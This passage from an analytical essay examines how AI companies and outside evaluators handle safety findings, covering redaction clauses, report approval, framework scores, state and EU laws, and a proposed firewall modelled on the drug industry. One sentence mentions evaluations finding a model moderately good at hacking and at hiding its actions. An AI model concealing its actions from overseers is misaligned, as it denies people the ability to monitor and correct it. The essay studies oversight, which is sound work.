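| Apollo's attestation clause | The managers' delay, unless Apollo could prove it in another way | That OpenAI declined to confirm something |
| Transluce's rule on internal-only models | All three facts | That the rule exists, and whether it affected the conclusions |

A company that can approve a whole text can use that power to protect either confidential information or its reputation, without giving a reason. Apollo's redaction clause best separates the two purposes, although it depends on OpenAI not stretching "confidential" to cover the failure rate.

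The rule excluding internal-only models from what Transluce can publish applies to good and bad results alike, but it does not bind OpenAI, which can still describe the same models when the news is good. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason for the rule, since competitors would like to know what it has not yet released. The excluded models include those that worried the employees who spoke to Axios. In return, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so some people with authority over the company can compare them with the published version.

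Transluce will also publish a record of the extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. Readers could then see whether most of the refusals concerned one subject. A similar record of redaction requests, including those OpenAI withdrew, would let readers check whether the company treated favourable and unfavourable details alike.

Notes about redactions are useful only if evaluators include them consistently. Suppose that, out of 100 reports, companies removed a damaging finding from 10 and made important redactions for good reasons in another 30. If evaluators cannot mention redactions, a reader can only assume that each report has a 10 percent chance of missing a damaging finding. If evaluators flag every important redaction, the chance is 25 percent for the 40 flagged reports and zero for the other 60. If they flag only half of the redactions of each kind, the chance is still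 about 6 percent for a report without a flag.

Evaluators can also report that withheld evidence exists without revealing it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who publish a safety case likewise state that they have withheld evidence, explain what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Readers can then distinguish a claim that rests on withheld evidence from one with no study behind it, such as Purdue's sentence on the OxyContin label.

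Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee is better placed to judge than a communications team, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to eventually go to a government body.

None of these clauses addresses the restraint METR described in its own work. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, even if it takes no money and controls every word of its report. Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the company periodically review its findings. Some trade-secret protections could increase evaluators' dependence on being invited back. If companies bar evaluators from working inside two of them at once, as they were discussing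 in October, an evaluator that falls out with one company will have no other embedded work.

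## Written rules at AI companies and the case for a firewall

An outside evaluator's contract at least specifies what the company can remove from the report. A company's own evaluators work under its safety framework and under internal rules that outsiders cannot read. Neither Anthropic's published policy nor OpenAI's published frameworks restrict who can edit a safety finding, so a product manager or press officer could rewrite one without breaking any public rule.

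### Who approves the report and who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see colleagues' criticisms of each Risk Report before they approve it. The report and the criticisms then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. Directors can therefore see where staff disagreed with a conclusion, but only after the two executives have decided. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its models' risks with those that other companies already create. The extra check makes sense there because a company racing its competitors will find that argument tempting.

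The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions and also receives reports that the company has broken its own policy, and these jobs can conflict. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied an earlier version of the policy and could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. The current version does not name the officer's supervisor, but it lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and it requires complaints about the officer to reach a board member.

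These procedures cover only Risk Reports. The policy has no approval procedure for system cards.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns American obligations to one of the group's companies and European obligations to an Irish subsidiary, but it does not name anyone who signs the model report. OpenAI must document why it accepts a model's remaining risks and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

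OpenAI's leaders decide on releases, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Descriptions of the committee's power differ. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would have the authority to delay a release, and the company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives it an "effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said it could "request delays" and would not reveal whether it had ever had to halt a release. Requesting a delay is a weaker power than withholding approval, because managers could turn down the request. However, the committee does seem to have real power, since Kolter later testified in court that it had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring.

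The committee is also fairly independent of management. It belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, Kolter does not sit on the company's own board, and Altman left the committee in 2024. Anthropic's policy gives its trustees no comparable general power over releases. But even a committee that can delay a launch may never learn that someone cut a sentence from the system card.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish less about who decides. Their rows in the table are based on Stelling and colleagues' reading of frameworks from 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

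| Company | Who approves the safety report | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, and in some cases the board and the Trust |
| OpenAI | Nobody named | Company leaders, with the Safety and Security Committee and the board above them |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody named | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" |
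| Meta | Nobody named | A leadership team |
| xAI | Nobody named, and no formal risk reporting to senior managers | Unclear |

Stelling and colleagues describe no rule at the last three companies that would keep communications or product staff from editing findings.

### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

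Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit, meaning a unit that checks the company's own processes and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because its framework falls under the company's general audit procedures, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. All 12 companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference.

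The scores measure only written commitments. A company may have stricter rules in private, or may ignore the ones it publishes. Low scores are also unsurprising when the standard comes from much older industries, though this explains some criteria better than others. A company that copied its competitors' best answer on every criterion would score 39 percent on analysing risk and 75 percent on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet, while good governance rules exist but companies have not adopted them. That is probably right about internal audit, since Google and Meta already have internal auditors for their finances.

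Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. It dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. But it also added rules that would probably earn it more than zero on interference. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except for confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic says the Trust has been able to request a review since April 2026 and must approve the reviewer.

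Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the conclusions. It is also unclear how the reviewers' freedom to publish fits with the right to sign off on new firms' reports, which Anthropic defended in October.

Neither Anthropic's new policy nor OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework creates an internal audit unit. About once a year, Anthropic pays for an outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but not on whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI relies on legal and compliance reviews.

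### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework. OpenAI's annualised revenue has passed $40 billion, according to TNW, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes.

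The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If Moore and colleagues are right about how bias works, most people who soften a finding are acting in good faith. The ban also would not cover a launch post that exaggerated how well a model follows ordinary instructions, because that is not a catastrophic risk.

A company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the published and full versions. But the company holds the full text, and the rule does not cover the evaluators' earlier drafts.

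SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. An evaluator who thought a system card misled readers about biological weapons could use these protections. A communications employee who had watched the card being edited would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Neither law generally protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

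New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

The European Union's code of practice focuses more on the people who do the work. Companies that sign it report on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office and usually have to bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include giving risk staff enough independence and suitable incentives to assess dangers without bias. That is the closest these rules come to requiring a firewall, but the code does not specify who should supervise those staff or who can edit their text. The public may see less than the regulator does. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of the fuller document the code requires.

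Several American states have turned to outside auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the new laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of those companies. How well this works will depend largely on whether an auditor that relies on developers' fees for its income counts as independent. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state certify evaluation organisations that show expertise and independence, but no company has to use one. Connecticut is trying a similar voluntary scheme, in which a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits.

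| Rule | What it requires of reports | What it requires of the people who write or check them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published risk summaries, no misleading statements, explained redactions | Protection for whistleblowers, but no rule on authors or editors |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A published framework and prompt incident reports | No rule on authors or editors |
| EU code of practice | Detailed model reports for the regulator | Outside evaluators in most cases, and some independence for risk staff |
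| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audits of catastrophic risk | Competent and financially independent auditors |
| SB 813 (California) | Nothing | Standards for evaluators that seek certification |

Congress may change this. A bill introduced in July 2026 would require assessments by licensed organisations every six months, and a separate draft would override some state laws.

### The drug firewall beside the AI companies' rules

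The seven parts of the drug industry's firewall have few complete equivalents in what Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| Drug companies | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Medical staff report to a senior doctor or scientist, not the head of sales | OpenAI's main risk researchers report to its head of safety. Anthropic's policy does not specify a reporting line. |
| Medical staff earn no commission on prescriptions | No published rule on evaluators' bonuses or shares |
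| Sales staff pass certain scientific questions to medical staff | No published rule on who answers questions about safety tests |
| Marketing has no say in education grants | Anthropic's Trust approves outside reviewers of Risk Reports |
| Medical staff can block a sales brochure | No published rule lets safety staff block a launch post |
| Scientists, not marketers, plan publications | Risk Reports follow a fixed schedule, but no rule keeps marketing staff out |
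| The compliance officer does not report to the top lawyer | OpenAI has both officers but does not publish the reporting line |

An AI company could, at little cost, give a reviewer the power to block sales text, as drug companies do. OpenAI's launch post called GPT-6 Astra the world's most aligned model, but the test it cited included only OpenAI's own models. A drug company's medical reviewer would normally ask for a comparison with competitors. Without one, OpenAI would probably have had to narrow the claim to "our most aligned model", which it used elsewhere in the same post.

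OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and helps determine which changes it needs. The framework exists partly to satisfy the law, so lawyers have to be involved. But their role needs care because they also defend the company, and a frank sentence about a model's weaknesses can be awkward in court. Drug companies keep the compliance officer separate from the top lawyer because of this kind of conflict.

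### Separate, embedded or outside

Supporters of a firewall can point to the valuation experiments, in which people favoured whoever they served even when paid a flat fee, and to the banks whose analysts lost their bias after strict separation and large penalties. Aviation offers a model closer to AI. The US regulator lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on their planes. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress let these employees keep doing this work but made it unlawful in 2020 for supervisors to interfere with them.

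A firewall would do less for AI than it does for drugs, though, because no regulator holds the raw test data. Researchers caught selective reporting on antidepressants by comparing journals with the FDA's files, and nobody could make that comparison for an AI safety team, however well separated. Drug reviewers can also check a claim against a label that seldom changes, whereas AI evaluators may revise their tests every month. Evaluators also need to talk constantly to the engineers who built the model, so a chaperone at every meeting, as the banks had, would slow them badly.

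Marketing motives also differ, because an AI company can gain from making a danger look larger. Its safety team can gain too, since its budget and prestige may grow if the danger seems greater. Keeping marketing staff away from the evaluators would not remove the safety team's motive.

The opposite approach is to put safety staff inside the teams that build the models. TNW gives the case for it in its article on OpenAI's disputed reorganisation. A central safety team can end up working at a distance from the models and filing warnings that nobody acts on. Staff who sit with the engineers hear about a change on the day it happens and can get a problem fixed before there is anything to report. Embedding staff this way also suits an industry whose tests change quickly.

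But embedded evaluators work among people trying to meet a launch date, and may report to one of them. If a company divides the evaluations by subject, it may also have nobody who sees all the results. One team might find a model moderately good at hacking and another find it moderately good at hiding its actions, without either recognizing how dangerous the combination is. Most of these problems come from who supervises the evaluators, not from where they sit. A company could let them work beside the engineers while a manager outside the product team set their pay and signed their report.

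Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that neither arrangement can work without outsiders. They think that companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and that testing before release misses harms that build up over months of use. They also point out that internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals. A message that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. A firewall would not fix this gap in testing, because it has nothing to do with sales.

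Their examples from other industries support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Drug companies run most trials of their own products, and aircraft manufacturers' employees help certify the aircraft. Outsiders check this work instead of taking it over.

Outside auditors could not at present replace independent safety reporting inside AI companies. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth level, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. Kalkar and colleagues add that qualified evaluators are few, and that many share social circles and views about AI risk with company staff. Kalkar and colleagues have some interest in the evaluation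 field's growth, because they propose an independent evaluation system and are affiliated with organisations in the field, but this point is unflattering to the field.

Companies can also use outside approval as advertising. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first refused the top grade. Investors trusted the ratings, but some top-rated securities were backed by risky mortgages. An AI company with a choice of evaluators could also switch to a more favorable one, then quote a narrow finding about one version of a model as if it covered everything the company sells.

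### A design that combines them

A company could combine protected insiders with outside checks. The table shows how five measures would affect the three distortions.

| Measure | Suppression | Softening | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Reveals missing tests and discarded runs | Stops the company from moving the limit afterwards | Little effect |
| Safety lead reporting to the board | Makes it harder to punish bad news | Helps only if directors see the evaluators' draft | Little effect |
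| Logged edits | Shows what people cut after the first draft | Shows who changed the wording | Helps only if the log covers launch posts |
| Right to publish dissent | Lets evaluators reveal that something is missing | Lets them correct the emphasis | Lets them object to exaggeration |
| Evaluators paid from a pool | Reduces the reason to stay quiet | Reduces the reason to be lenient | Evaluators may still want attention |

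For the invented model that gave usable help in 12 of 100 trials, when the limit was 10, the evaluators would register a sealed plan with an outside body before testing and send that body all the results afterwards, as in drug trials. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar plan for outside evaluators, with a written reason for every later change. Evaluators could still revise their tests each month, but they would date each revision, and the report would separate planned tests from later exploration.

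Registration would also limit the effect of chance. Repeating unwelcome runs gave the model, whose true rate was 12 percent, about a 40 percent chance of ending up below the limit. A plan that fixed 200 attempts in advance, with a limit of 20, would reduce that chance to about 16 percent. An outside evaluator could also object to a test that was too easy when the plan arrived, but only if the outside body let the evaluator read the plan.

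The safety lead would report to a board committee with no executives on it, and the company would need the committee's consent to dismiss the lead or cut their pay. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, have a similar protection, because separate trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on this role without much change. The arrangement would fail if the directors wanted the launch as badly as the managers did, as they well might before a stock market listing.

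Once the evaluators had finished their draft, the company would log every change to a finding, with the name of the person who asked for it and the reason. In the invented example, the log would show whether a security specialist, a lawyer or a press officer had removed the warning that nobody had tried to get around the safeguards. The safety lead would have to approve these changes and any safety claim in the launch post.

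An internal audit unit could check a sample of the log. If 10 of 200 edits had softened a finding, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. But people who know their edits are recorded may ask for changes in conversation instead, or evaluators may write a milder first draft to avoid the argument. Lawyers would also worry about creating evidence for future lawsuits, and might want to run the process themselves so that the company could claim legal privilege. If the company agreed, nobody outside it could read the log.

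Evaluators who still disagreed with the final text could publish a short statement in the system card. The company could remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but not the disagreement itself. Anthropic already passes internal comments to its board and Trust, and shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so it would mainly need to publish some of the internal criticism.

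The value of this right depends on whether evaluators dare to use it, and in a team of five, even an unsigned dissent would be easy to trace. Suppose evaluators privately disagree with 20 percent of reports. If they publish their disagreement eight times out of ten, there is about a 5 percent chance that they disagreed with a report published without dissent. If they publish it only one time in ten, that chance is about 18 percent, which is so close to the original 20 percent that readers learn almost nothing from the absence of dissent.

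Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and its administrator would choose and pay the outside evaluator for each job. The companies would have no part in running the fund. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess, so Goodfire could not both help OpenAI fix its training and count as an independent evaluator.

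Kalkar and colleagues cite the board that oversees the auditors of American companies. Companies fund the board through compulsory fees, which is a good precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning the evaluators, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The Gujarat trial is a closer match because it assigned auditors at random, though AI evaluators would probably need assignments lasting several years.

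A company could adopt the first four measures by itself, though it would need an outside body to hold the test plans. The law would need to require companies to pay into the pool, because a company that disliked its evaluators' findings could stop contributing to a voluntary one. Meta's Oversight Board similarly depends on Meta to top up its irrevocable trust, which Meta funded with $130 million to last six years.
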